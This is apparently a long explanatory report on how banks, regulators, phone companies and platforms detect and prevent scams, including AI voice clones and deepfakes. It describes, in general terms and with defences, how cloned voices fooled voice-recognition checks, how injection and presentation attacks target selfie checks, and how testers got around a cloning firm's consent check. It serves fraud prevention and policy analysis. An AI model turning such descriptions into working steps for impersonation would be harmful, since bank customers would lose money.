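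A fraudulent payment is hard to detect when the customer means to make it, because a deceived customer uses their usual phone and the right password. A thief usually has to log in from a strange device, and may have to change the password or contact details, which the bank can notice. UK Finance reports that British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025. It gives no such figure for authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

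Even the amount may look normal. The average fraudulent APP payment over Faster Payments, Britain's instant payment system, was about £950 in 2025. The average for all Faster Payments, calculated from Pay.UK's *Quarterly Statistical Report* (2026), was about £870.

### Seventy-two alerts for each fraud

Because fraud is rare, monitoring produces many false alarms, as the payee checks do. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a system catches 70 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest payments. In a million payments, it would flag 70 of the 100 frauds and about 5,000 of the 999,900 honest payments, so only about one alert in 72 would be correct.

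The invented fraud rate is close to the real British one. UK Finance's members counted 519,433 APP fraud payments in 2025, including 486,050 over Faster Payments. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, processed 5,548 million payments that year, so about 1 in 11,400 was a known APP fraud. Excluding standing orders and payments scheduled in advance leaves 4,738 million, which makes the rate about 1 in 9,700. Counting unreported frauds would raise the rate.

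At the same accuracy, monitoring every Faster Payment would wrongly flag about 28 million honest payments a year, or 76,000 a day. If each check took ten minutes, the work would take about 2,900 full-time staff. At £40,000 each, they would cost about £116 million a year, which looks affordable beside the £461 million that APP fraudsters took over Faster Payments in 2025. But the checks would stop fraud only if staff could tell which explanations to disbelieve. They would hear 71 honest explanations for each false one, which may sound much the same.

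If a bank raises its threshold, it gets fewer false alarms but misses more frauds. These settings, also invented, show the trade-off for a million payments.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 of 100 | 5,000 | 1 in 72 |
| Medium | 40 of 100 | 500 | 1 in 14 |
| High | 15 of 100 | 50 | 1 in 4 |

This is why banks reserve phone calls for the highest scores and use automatic warnings lower down.

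If AI only increased the number of scams, a larger share of alerts would be correct. With 200 frauds per million payments instead of 100, the low threshold would produce 140 correct alerts and still 5,000 false ones. Losses would rise, but monitoring would still work. A change in the kind of payment would weaken monitoring more. If AI makes conversation cheap enough that stealing £50 at a time is worthwhile, the amount stops being a useful clue, and the bank has less reason to spend ten minutes on each alert.

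### The payee who becomes trusted

Investment and romance scams are the hardest for monitoring to catch, and British losses to both reached a record in 2025. UK Finance explains that people who believe the payee is genuine are likely to go ahead whatever the warning says. These scams also often start with small payments, which don't look unusual.

The early payments test the victim, and once a few have gone through, the bank also treats the payee as familiar. By the figures in the first table, a payment to an existing payee is nine times as common among honest payments as among frauds, so the payee's familiarity now lowers the estimated chance of fraud from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 90,000. In its cases, the FCA found that a payee the firm perceived as trusted was less likely to set off later alerts.

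Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, which in principle gives a bank many chances to catch them. If each of ten payments had an independent 20 per cent chance of raising an alert, the bank would get an alert in about nine scams out of ten. But the chances aren't independent when each payment makes the next look safer. One victim in the FCA's review lost over £72,000 in a year through 403 payments averaging about £180, and the firm admitted that it had not noticed.

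Some of the failures were harder to excuse. One firm missed six overseas payments totalling more than £131,000 by a customer who had never sent money abroad like that. Other firms did better by combining ordinary facts, such as spending on dating sites followed by a loan that the customer promptly sent to a money transfer service. So part of the problem is that banks use their data badly, which better software could presumably help with.

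When a bank stops a payment, it normally asks the customer about it. In 42 per cent of the FCA's cases, victims gave misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. One supplied fabricated documents. Another made 15 international payments worth £190,000 in a branch, saying they were for a property. Staff didn't ask for paperwork or ask why the money was going to accounts in several names. A third was more or less truthful, telling the bank that a "partner" in the military in Iraq could accept only cryptocurrency. Staff spoke to that customer four times and still let the payments continue.

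Scammers used to spend time coaching victims, but a language model could now write a plausible answer to each of the bank's questions. The FCA's review doesn't mention this, and the victims it describes misled their banks anyway, so it was unsafe even before AI to assume that customers would tell their bank the truth.

Better questioning helped in some cases. One employee sent a victim case studies of romance scams, and when the employee rang back, the victim had recognised the similarities. By contrast, a firm that relied heavily on standard chat scripts missed opportunities in nearly all its cases. The FCA selected only frauds that had succeeded, so its review can't show how often either approach works.

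### Warnings and delays

*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, published by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, argues that showing warnings on every payment may wear out customers' attention until they tap through by habit. Banks are tempted to do so because warnings cost little. The paper suggests aiming warnings at riskier payments and making clear what the customer should do.

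An experiment with a mock banking app supports that advice. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) found that redesigning the prompts that tell a customer what to do next could cut the success of fraud dramatically, while traditional risk warnings had much weaker effects. In a preliminary analysis, Britain's open banking body, which worked with the researchers, describes tests that randomly assigned people to different versions of an app and paid them more for legitimate payments and less for fraudulent ones (Open Banking, 2021).

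Random assignment makes this good evidence about the design of warning screens, but it is weaker evidence about how victims respond to them. Victims have often spent weeks in contact with someone they trust, who may have told them to expect the warning. A participant who loses part of a survey fee has no such relationship to protect. The redesigned prompts probably work best on people who are in a hurry or slightly doubtful, such as a house buyer who has been sent new account details for their solicitor.

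Delays help victims who want to make the payment by giving them time to talk to someone else. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the instruction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's large retail banks impose a waiting period when a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details. Since October 2025 they have also blocked or held transfers that would drain most of a large balance.

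A four-day hold could stop scams that depend on urgency, such as those where the scammer poses as a police officer or chief executive. But a romance scammer can wait four days, and may use the time to explain away the bank's concerns. Banks usually combine the delay with questions and warnings, so trials that measure the effect of the delay alone would be valuable.

British bank branches have a stronger form of delay. Under the Banking Protocol, staff who suspect that a customer is a victim can ring the police, who send officers to the branch. UK Finance says this prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, through 12,034 emergency calls. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to the branch for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in a van.

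That is more than the £35.8 million that customers lost to APP fraud through branches in the same year, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same payments. But only 1 per cent of APP payments went through a branch in 2025, while 79 per cent went through mobile apps, where no cashier can notice that a customer looks frightened. Firms also told the FCA that even a police visit under the protocol doesn't always end the fraudster's influence over the customer.

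### The account at the other end

Even when the customer wants to make the payment, the account that receives it often shows unusual activity. A money mule's account might take in several large payments from people with no connection to its owner and send the money on within minutes. The mule's bank can see this pattern even if each payment looked normal to the sender's bank. In the first table, the receiving account was by far the strongest clue.

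Receiving banks had little financial reason to look for scam payments until October 2024, when new British rules made them pay half of what victims get back. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that banks have since strengthened their checks on both incoming and outgoing payments. In the first year of the rules, the average monthly value of APP scams over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

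The evaluators admit that they had no comparison group, because the rules applied to every bank at once. Part of their evidence that the rules helped is that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest initial rates. That is reasonable evidence, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards even without a new policy. The figures are also of little use for judging long-running investment scams, which victims report late, and they don't isolate the effect of monitoring incoming payments.

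A gang can help its mules avoid notice by passing money through a second layer of accounts that never receive anything directly from a victim. Fraudsters also direct victims to open new accounts in their own names, move their savings there, and pay the criminals from the new bank, which has no history to judge the payment against. The FCA says such banks should check incoming payments as well as outgoing ones.

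Sharing information between banks addresses this weakness, because one bank rarely holds the whole chain. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), police gave participating banks the account numbers and holders' names of known scam accounts. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. By the end of June, the authorities had also restricted 1,423 money mules' access to services such as banking.

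British banks share far more records, but the benefit is less clear. UK Finance's members exchanged over 929,000 pieces of intelligence in 2025, which it estimates saved £4.9 million, or about £5 per record. Much of that intelligence may concern things other than mules, such as compromised cards, and it may help in ways that nobody counts. Still, the difference suggests that a short list of confirmed scam accounts is more useful than a large volume of reports. The FCA also mentions a service from the fraud-prevention body Cifas that lets a bank learn whether a customer is already a known victim elsewhere.

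### When the customer refuses to stop

Police sometimes know someone is a fraud victim before the victim does. In Operation Level Up, the FBI uses reports and other information to find people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and contacts them. According to the FBI, it notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78 per cent of whom had not known they were being scammed. Agents persuaded one man not to cash in $750,000 of his pension savings and a woman not to sell her house. They referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

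Police and banks in Singapore do something similar by text message. In the first half of 2026, they sent over 11,700 texts to more than 9,180 likely victims and averted an estimated S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 a person. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a two-month operation that averted over S$38 million, or about S$63,000 per attempt. CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026) describes another, which alerted over 2,700 customers and averted potential losses of about S$17,000 per customer.

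These sums depend on a guess about how much more the victims would have sent, and the totals may overlap. The median reported scam in Singapore cost S$1,350, and the average about S$24,400. The alerts are probably worthwhile even if the true savings are a small fraction of the estimates, since a text costs almost nothing.

Some people keep paying scammers after the police have spoken to them. Singapore passed a law to address this in January 2025, after a period in which victims made 86 per cent of scam transfers themselves, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. The minister who presented the law cited a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. Police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they believe the person is likely to send money to a scammer, or to withdraw cash or borrow for one. The Star's *Police can freeze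 bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) says the police consider whether the victim has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer.

A restriction order lasts 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports that police had issued 12 orders by mid-February 2026. Victims can still ask for money for daily expenses, and ten had done so, with police approval. Police lifted one order because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Two others ran out after the fifth extension, and the ministry doesn't say whether those people had stopped believing the scammer.

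By the end of June, the number of orders had reached 18 in the law's first year. Police recorded 16,821 scams in the last six months of that year, so the orders are a last resort. They also override an adult's wishes about their own money, which is a good reason to use them rarely. A member of parliament had asked whether banks could apply milder limits, such as a cap on transfers, instead of requiring an application for each withdrawal. The ministry replied that this would require significant changes to the banks' systems and was not a priority.

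### What banks' own AI has added

Banks used machine learning to score payments well before chatbots existed, so it is hard to say what recent AI has contributed. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell these systems, write in their foreword to UK Finance's report that advances in AI let banks identify and stop scams in real time, but they do not say what share of scams any product catches. They also say that prevented losses are outpacing criminals' gains. The value of fraud that banks prevented did rise 11 per cent in 2025, while total losses rose 4 per cent. But the prevention figure covers only unauthorised fraud, and losses from APP fraud, in which the customer willingly makes the payment, rose 19 per cent.

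The longest data series that might show an effect of transaction monitoring covers unauthorised transfers through online, phone and mobile banking. Banks stopped 60 per cent of what criminals tried to take in 2016, 68 per cent in 2018, 52 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2025. The 2025 share is the highest of the decade, but only slightly above that of 2018. Other changes, such as stronger login checks, also affect these figures.

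Singapore's financial regulator, with several banks and government bodies, is still testing whether AI models trained on data from many banks detect more scam payments than existing systems. The texts to victims in Singapore rely partly on robotic process automation, which does repetitive office tasks by fixed rules and doesn't require machine learning.

A bank could measure the benefit of a new model by scoring the same payments with the old and new models for some months and comparing how many frauds each found for the same number of alerts. Banks may well do this privately. It is reasonable for them not to publish the details, since criminals would read them, but a regulator could collect the results and publish an average.

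### Getting the money back

If monitoring fails, the bank can still try to recall the payment, as Fideuram did. If the money has already moved on, someone has to ask the next bank as well. In the United States, an FBI team helps with such requests. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and it got $679 million (58 per cent) frozen.

The typical victim's chance of recovery is lower than that. The $1.16 billion is under 6 per cent of the losses people reported to the FBI that year, and the team presumably gets the cases in which somebody acted quickly and the money was still in a bank. The amount frozen is about 3 per cent of all reported losses, and a freeze doesn't mean the victim has the money back.

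Freezing one account can protect other victims. In March 2025 a property buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fake title company. The FBI team had the account frozen and found that its owner was himself a scam victim who had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, aware of the earlier freeze, warned the city's bank, which recalled the money.

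Instant payments leave less time to catch fraud. Vocalink, which runs the infrastructure behind Faster Payments, says the system moves up to £1 million immediately, at any hour of any day. A mule can forward the money on a Sunday night before the victim has told anyone. Holding a payment for an hour before it leaves therefore helps far more than recalling it an hour sooner.

Cryptocurrency payments are harder to recover because transfers are irreversible and no bank can freeze a private wallet. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police froze S$89.7 million in ordinary money, about 26 per cent of losses that didn't involve cryptocurrency. They froze about S$8 million in cryptocurrency, or 12 per cent of cryptocurrency losses. The comparison is rough because some of the frozen money may come from earlier scams. In the United States, fake cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.2 billion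 of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing to investment fraud in 2025.

Many of these victims first move money from their bank to an account in their own name at a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange. A check on the payee finds nothing wrong, and Britain's reimbursement rules don't cover such transfers, so banks have less financial incentive to stop them. Some firms in the FCA's review investigated customers' first cryptocurrency payments anyway, and found people acting under a fraudster's influence. At that point the money is still in the customer's exchange account, and the scammer needs one more transfer to take it.

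## Do voice and face checks still prove identity to a bank?

A thief who can pass for a bank's customer can take money without the customer's help, and a gang that can pass for somebody else can open accounts to receive stolen money. Many banks guard against this with biometric checks, in which software compares a person's body or behaviour with a record. Some checks compare a caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer, and others compare a new applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

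### How a bank recognises a voice

A customer enrols by speaking briefly, often repeating a set phrase. Software turns the recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes the voice. When someone later calls claiming to be that customer, the software makes a second voiceprint, scores how similar the two are, and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

The software can let in the wrong person (a false acceptance) or turn away the real customer (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, as in these invented figures.

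| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Real customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 2% | 2% |
| High | 0.01% | 8% |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts strangers and rejects real customers equally often, which is 2 per cent here. Researchers use it to compare systems with a single number, and lower is better. A bank would set a higher threshold, because this one would let in one stranger in 50, and a rejected customer can try again or prove their identity another way.

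*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the fourth revision of the US standards agency NIST's rules for government online services, sets error limits for biometric systems. A system may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and should reject the right one less than 5 per cent of the time. But the first figure applies to strangers who make no effort to resemble the customer, and NIST warns that it "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

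### What a clone does to the error rate

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices on a voice-recognition model set to accept the wrong person 0.01 per cent of the time. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The model accepted 43 per cent of one program's clones, 56 per cent of another's and 83 per cent of the third's.

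The paper's conclusion that clones can easily get past commercial systems goes further than its experiment supports. The researchers tested a model they had trained themselves, not one that a bank was using, and they don't report playing the clones over a phone line. Also, few customers have 20 minutes of clear speech online. But the test shows that a very low false acceptance rate doesn't protect against clones.

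A bank can add a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. The researchers' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on clones from the programs it had trained on. The rate was 24.84 per cent on 326 clips, about half of them from eight speech generators that were not in its training data. Background noise raised the rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, but training on noisy recordings lowered it to 2.55 per cent.

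Suppose a bank uses both a voice check that accepts 56 per cent of clones and a clone detector, and that their mistakes are independent. If the detector was trained on clones made with the criminal's software, about one clone in 200 gets past both. If it wasn't, about one in seven does, and the detector also rejects a quarter of genuine callers. The bank could make the detector less strict so that it rejects fewer customers, but it would then miss more clones.

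The best-known test on a real bank is almost four years old. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (February 2023), reporter Joseph Cox described cloning his own voice from about five minutes of speech and calling Lloyds Bank. The bank asked for his date of birth and a spoken phrase. Its system rejected several attempts with the cloned voice before accepting one, and he could then get his balance and a list of recent payments.

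Cox had a clean recording and knew his own date of birth, so a thief would have found it harder. But he used a free service from early 2023, and voice cloning has improved a great deal since. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that security auditors have also got past the systems banks use, with easily available cloning tools.

People could fool these checks before AI. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice, after several attempts. Most thieves don't have a close relative of the victim to help them, but voice cloning gives any thief with a good recording roughly the same chance as the twin had.

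### Opening an account with a selfie

To open an account remotely, a new customer usually goes through four steps:

1. The customer photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software looks for signs of forgery.
2. The customer takes a selfie or a short video.
3. Software compares that face with the photograph on the document.
4. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the customer to turn their head, or by looking for the flat surface of a screen.

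Criminals can attack the last three steps in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and insert false images into the data sent to the bank. A liveness check that looks for paper, rubber or screens may find nothing wrong with an injected video, because none of those objects was filmed.

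This distinction hardly exists in telephone banking. A bank's app can examine the phone it runs on to check whether the camera is genuine, but a caller can play any sound down an ordinary phone line, and the bank does not control the microphone.

NIST requires organisations that check identities remotely to look for signs of injection, such as software that imitates a camera, and to analyse every image for manipulation. In a live video session, staff must also ask the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as passing an object in front of their face. The agency says that all types of remote check are vulnerable in some way, and that liveness checks make injection harder but cannot stop every case.

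NIST's limits allow software that inspects documents to accept up to one forgery in ten and reject up to one genuine document in ten. They also allow a system to accept just under 7 per cent of presentation attacks, such as a false face shown to the camera. If errors in the document and face checks were independent, up to about seven in every 1,000 attempts with a forged document and a false face would succeed. That rate would discourage a forger working by hand, but it might not discourage a gang that generates documents and faces by software. Banks therefore also need to notice when many applications come from the same device or follow the same pattern, and NIST recommends checking for both.

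### Forged documents in use

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, said in a November alert that banks' reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023 and often involved altered or generated identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with documents that banks suspected were AI-made, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other crimes, including APP fraud. The alert doesn't give the number of cases, and most of its evidence is banks' suspicions, not proof.

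Banks often discovered these forgeries only when they rechecked the documents used to open an account. Sometimes an image search matched the customer's photograph to an online gallery of generated faces. In other cases the account's activity first made the bank suspicious, perhaps only after stolen money had arrived.

FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks but acknowledges that criminals may be able to generate responses to them. It says these responses may contain inconsistencies, and that some applicants avoid the check by claiming repeated technical problems. That advice is two years old, and generated video has improved since.

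Hong Kong police described an early case in which criminals beat face checks. In 2023, the police arrested six people over a scheme that used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. The police said the group used deepfakes at least 20 times to imitate the person on the card and trick facial recognition software.

British figures do not show a wave of forged applications. According to UK Finance, criminals who opened card accounts in other people's names took £16.1 million in 2025, 17 per cent less than in 2024 and about half the 2023 total. But this count would miss many of the accounts that matter most to fraud gangs. An account opened in an invented name that only receives stolen money is not card fraud, and there is no impersonated customer to report it. A gang can also pay a real person to open an account, and this money mule's genuine face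 and passport will pass all these checks.

### Software that looks for fakes

Banks could check selfies and videos with deepfake detectors, which often do very well in published tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tested eight detectors on videos from social media. One of the strongest got 99 per cent right on the dataset researchers usually use, but 69 per cent on the social media videos.

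The researchers give two main reasons why detectors make mistakes. Most of the collections commonly used to train them contain fakes made by methods more than three years old, so a detector learns to recognise flaws that newer software doesn't leave. Real videos have also been heavily processed. In one test, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that a detector classified as fake from 27 to 39 per cent, and heavy brightening raised the share of fakes it missed from 22 to 35 per cent. Many phones can retouch selfies in this way.

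*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found a similar drop with fakes that circulated in 2024. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Compared with the collections their makers had tested them on, the AUC of freely available detectors was lower by an average of 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. None scored above 0.58 without further training. Commercial products did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

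Some of this gap can be closed. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the weaker free methods more carefully and raised its accuracy on the same fakes by 18 points to 81 per cent, just below the best commercial product's 82. That suggests earlier tests underestimated the free detectors. But a detector with 81 per cent accuracy would still wrongly flag roughly one honest applicant in five.

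Tests on social media images are also unfair to a bank in some respects, because a bank can require a single face, in good light, looking straight ahead, with no captions or stickers. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) came closer to a bank's situation, testing detectors on more than 500,000 generated images with identity checks in mind. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6, and they did considerably worse after ordinary image compression, which is common in the images banks receive.

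Companies that sell identity checks now have their defences against injection tested too. iProov (2025) says its face check passed at a high level when an accredited laboratory tested it against a European specification for injection attacks. In July 2026 Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that an American certification scheme had added criteria for detecting injection. These tests help a bank choose a supplier because they set a minimum standard, but they can't show how a product will perform against software that appears the year after.

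### Why telephone banking losses fell

British losses from unauthorised transfers through telephone banking fell 53 per cent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest total UK Finance has recorded. We might expect these losses to rise if voice clones defeat banks' checks. The table gives UK Finance's figures for selected years, with the average worked out from them.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
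|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | £29.6m | £23.6m | £14.7m | £16.7m | £7.9m |
| Cases | 10,495 | 11,199 | 3,076 | 3,733 | 2,904 |
| Average loss per case | £2,820 | £2,110 | £4,780 | £4,470 | £2,720 |

UK Finance says voice biometric software "continues to be an effective prevention tool" and adds that fewer people now bank by phone. It gives no figures for either effect.

The software was probably not the main reason losses fell in 2025. A voice check decides who gets into an account, so it should mostly affect the number of cases, which fell by 22 per cent to only slightly below the 2022 level. If the average loss had stayed at its 2024 level, total losses would have been about £13 million. More than half of the fall therefore came from thieves taking less each time, which could be due to lower payment limits, better monitoring or a few large cases dropping out.

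A voice check that is easy to beat can still stop most thieves if few of them try. Suppose 1,000 thieves call with stolen bank details, and the check stops everyone who uses their own voice but only half of those who use a clone. If ten use a clone, five get in, and the bank can truthfully say that the check stopped 99.5 per cent of the thieves. If 500 use a clone, 250 get in, even though the software is just as good.

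Lloyds similarly told Vice in 2023 that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers, that criminals preferred more common methods, and that voice checks had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud. That is plausible because a thief using a cloned voice needs both a recording of the customer and their bank details, and gets about £2,700 if he succeeds. In 2025, criminals took about 73 times as much through APP fraud as through telephone banking fraud.

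The figures may also miss some uses of a cloned voice, because they count only money that a criminal transfers through telephone banking. A criminal could use the clone to learn a customer's balance and recent payments, as Cox did, then call the customer, pose as the bank and quote those details. UK Finance would record any resulting loss as APP fraud.

Low losses therefore show that few criminals have had a reason to use a clone, not that the check still works against one. If software makes it cheap to match recordings with stolen bank details, that reason could appear quickly, and the bank might get little warning.

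### A key on the phone instead of a voice

NIST's guidelines prohibit services from using voice comparison to authenticate people. They allow face and fingerprint checks only alongside a physical device that the customer holds, and they require services to offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. One reason for these restrictions is that biometric features are not secret. Anyone can photograph a face, and its owner can't replace it as they would a stolen password. The guidelines cover American government services, so they don't bind private banks.

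The usual replacement is a cryptographic key on the customer's phone, often called a passkey. When the customer registers, the phone creates two linked numbers, keeps one as the private key, and sends the bank the other as the public key. At each login, the bank sends a fresh random number, the phone signs it with the private key, and the bank uses the public key to check the signature. The customer may unlock the private key with a face or fingerprint, but the phone does that check itself, so a criminal with a perfect copy of the customer's face still needs the phone.

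A passkey also prevents a common trick that has nothing to do with AI, in which criminals persuade people to read out the one-time codes that banks send by text. The customer has no code to read out, and the passkey's signature is tied to the bank's own web address, so a false website can't pass it on to the real bank. Some passkeys are copied between devices through a cloud account, though, so anyone who takes over that account may get the key. At its highest level of security, NIST doesn't allow keys that can be copied.

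Supervisors elsewhere have moved in the same direction, with different rules. Singapore's main retail banks agreed in 2024 to stop using one-time codes at login for customers who have a digital token, a similar kind of key, on their phones. When setting up a token is riskier, they also check the customer's face against government records through Singpass, the national digital identity. Since 2019 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has told banks that when they open accounts remotely, they must authenticate the identity document and match the applicant to it. European payment rules require two independent proofs from three categories: something the customer knows, has or is. In 2019 the European Banking Authority listed voice recognition as an acceptable example of something the customer is, so a European bank could count it as one of the two proofs, although NIST now forbids it.

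Digital identity documents could protect account opening as passkeys protect logins. A government signs the data in a digital driving licence or a passport's chip, and the bank checks the signature. An image generator can draw a convincing passport page, but it can't produce the government's signature. EU law gave member states until about the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, an app that holds such documents. Signature checks make forged documents much less useful, but a mule can still open an account with a genuine one.

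Voice checks fail the control test more clearly than anything else a bank uses, and no threshold can fix that. A photograph of a document also fails. Face checks with a liveness test fall between passing and failing, because the bank can still learn something about the camera and the phone, but it is then relying more on the device than on the face. None of this matters much for APP fraud, because the real customer logs in with their own phone.

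Banks should still be careful about what they replace voice checks with. Lloyds argued that its voice check was safer than asking customers for personal facts, and it was probably right, because criminals can buy dates of birth. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* notes that when a voice system locks out a genuine customer, banks usually fall back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with staff. Criminals may therefore be able to get an easier test by deliberately failing the voice check.

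Passkeys have a similar problem when a customer loses a phone. NIST lets a service restore access by repeating the original identity check or by using recovery codes, which the customer can save in advance or receive through a trusted contact. For most accounts with two-step login, it asks for two codes obtained in different ways, or one code plus another login method the customer still has. If the bank repeats the identity check instead, the customer may have to send a document and a selfie again, and a criminal who can fake those can register a new phone.

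## Which duties fall on phone companies, platforms and AI firms, and who bears the loss?

A bank usually encounters a fraud only after the customer has been deceived. According to UK Finance, 66 per cent of British APP fraud cases in 2025 began online and accounted for 32 per cent of losses, while 17 per cent began with a phone call or text message and accounted for 28 per cent. The average loss was therefore more than three times as high in the phone and text cases. Many of the online cases are small purchase scams. These shares are rough because they depend on what victims told their banks, and the banks couldn't establish where 11 per cent of the cases began.

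British law makes banks repay most of these victims but asks nothing comparable of the companies that carried the advert or the call.

### Which number is really calling?

Criminals can make a victim's phone display someone else's number, such as the bank's, when they call. This is called spoofing, and it works because phone networks have traditionally passed on whatever number the caller's side supplies.

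Since 2021 the United States has required large phone companies to sign calls digitally. The company where a call starts signs the displayed number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The signature has three grades. With the top grade, the first company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. With the middle grade it vouches only for the customer, and with the bottom grade it reports only where the call entered its network. The signature is lost if the call crosses older equipment that can't carry it.

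A caller ID grade is only as reliable as the phone company that gives it. Lingo Telecom put the January 2024 calls imitating President Biden's voice on the network and gave them the top grade, even though they displayed somebody else's number. It paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator. A fraudster can also rent a number lawfully and receive an accurate top grade.

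Britain chose a cruder and cheaper method. In 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, decided not to require signatures for the time being. It tells phone companies to block calls from abroad that display a British landline number, since few honest callers have reason to display one. BT reported stopping up to a million calls a day in the first month. Calls showing mobile numbers are harder to block, because British customers on holiday ring home from their own numbers, so the network has to check whether the phone is roaming. In November 2025 the main mobile networks promised to close that gap within a year.

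Singapore did something similar for text messages, with a register of the organisations allowed to use a name as the sender. Text scams there fell by 64 per cent between late 2021 and mid-2022, but that period began during a wave of fake bank texts, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

None of these controls depends on how the caller sounds, so voice cloning doesn't weaken them. They protect people who trust the number on the screen. They don't help when the criminal uses his own number and makes an excuse for it, as the impostors did with Fideuram and Ferrari. They also don't cover most calls made through messaging apps.

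### Who paid for the advert?

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect people on Facebook and Instagram from scam adverts. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these adverts had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission says Meta didn't properly assess tactics such as AI-generated footage of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment, and didn't do enough to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. Meta "firmly" rejected it, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report.

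A platform can look for scam adverts by examining their content or checking who bought them. AI makes the first method harder, because a gang can produce a hundred different versions of an advert. Outside information helps platforms find these adverts. When UK Finance and one large platform tested adding intelligence from banks to the platform's screening, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30 per cent. UK Finance doesn't give the starting rate, but if the platform had been catching 40 scam adverts in every 100, it would have caught 52 with the banks' intelligence.

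Verifying who is buying an advert works regardless of how good the footage is. If a platform requires proof of identity before it sells an advert, a gang needs a new identity each time the platform bans it. Reuters reported in late 2025, citing internal Meta documents, that scam adverts fell steeply in Taiwan after the law there required verification, but that some of the blocked advertisers moved to other countries. According to the documents, verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion.

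Gangs can get round this check too, by hijacking an honest firm's account or paying someone for the use of their identity, as they pay money mules. For investment adverts, a platform can also check whether the financial regulator has authorised the advertiser, as Google has done in Britain since 2021, and a criminal can't get onto the regulator's register by generating a document.

British platforms have had a legal duty to tackle fraud in users' posts since March 2025, under the Online Safety Act. The Act's rules on fraudulent paid adverts need separate codes of practice, and Which? says repeated delays have pushed these back to 2027 at the earliest.

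### Checks at the AI companies

Only two of the six voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports tested in 2025 required more than a ticked box as proof of consent. One required the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. The other required a recording made on the spot, but the researchers got around that check.

Such checks take honest users a minute and probably deter a casual criminal. A gang will pick whichever product has the weakest check, so careful checks at five companies out of six would achieve little. Nobody enforces checks on free programs that run on a private computer, and such programs made the clones that fooled the voice-recognition model in Hong's experiment.

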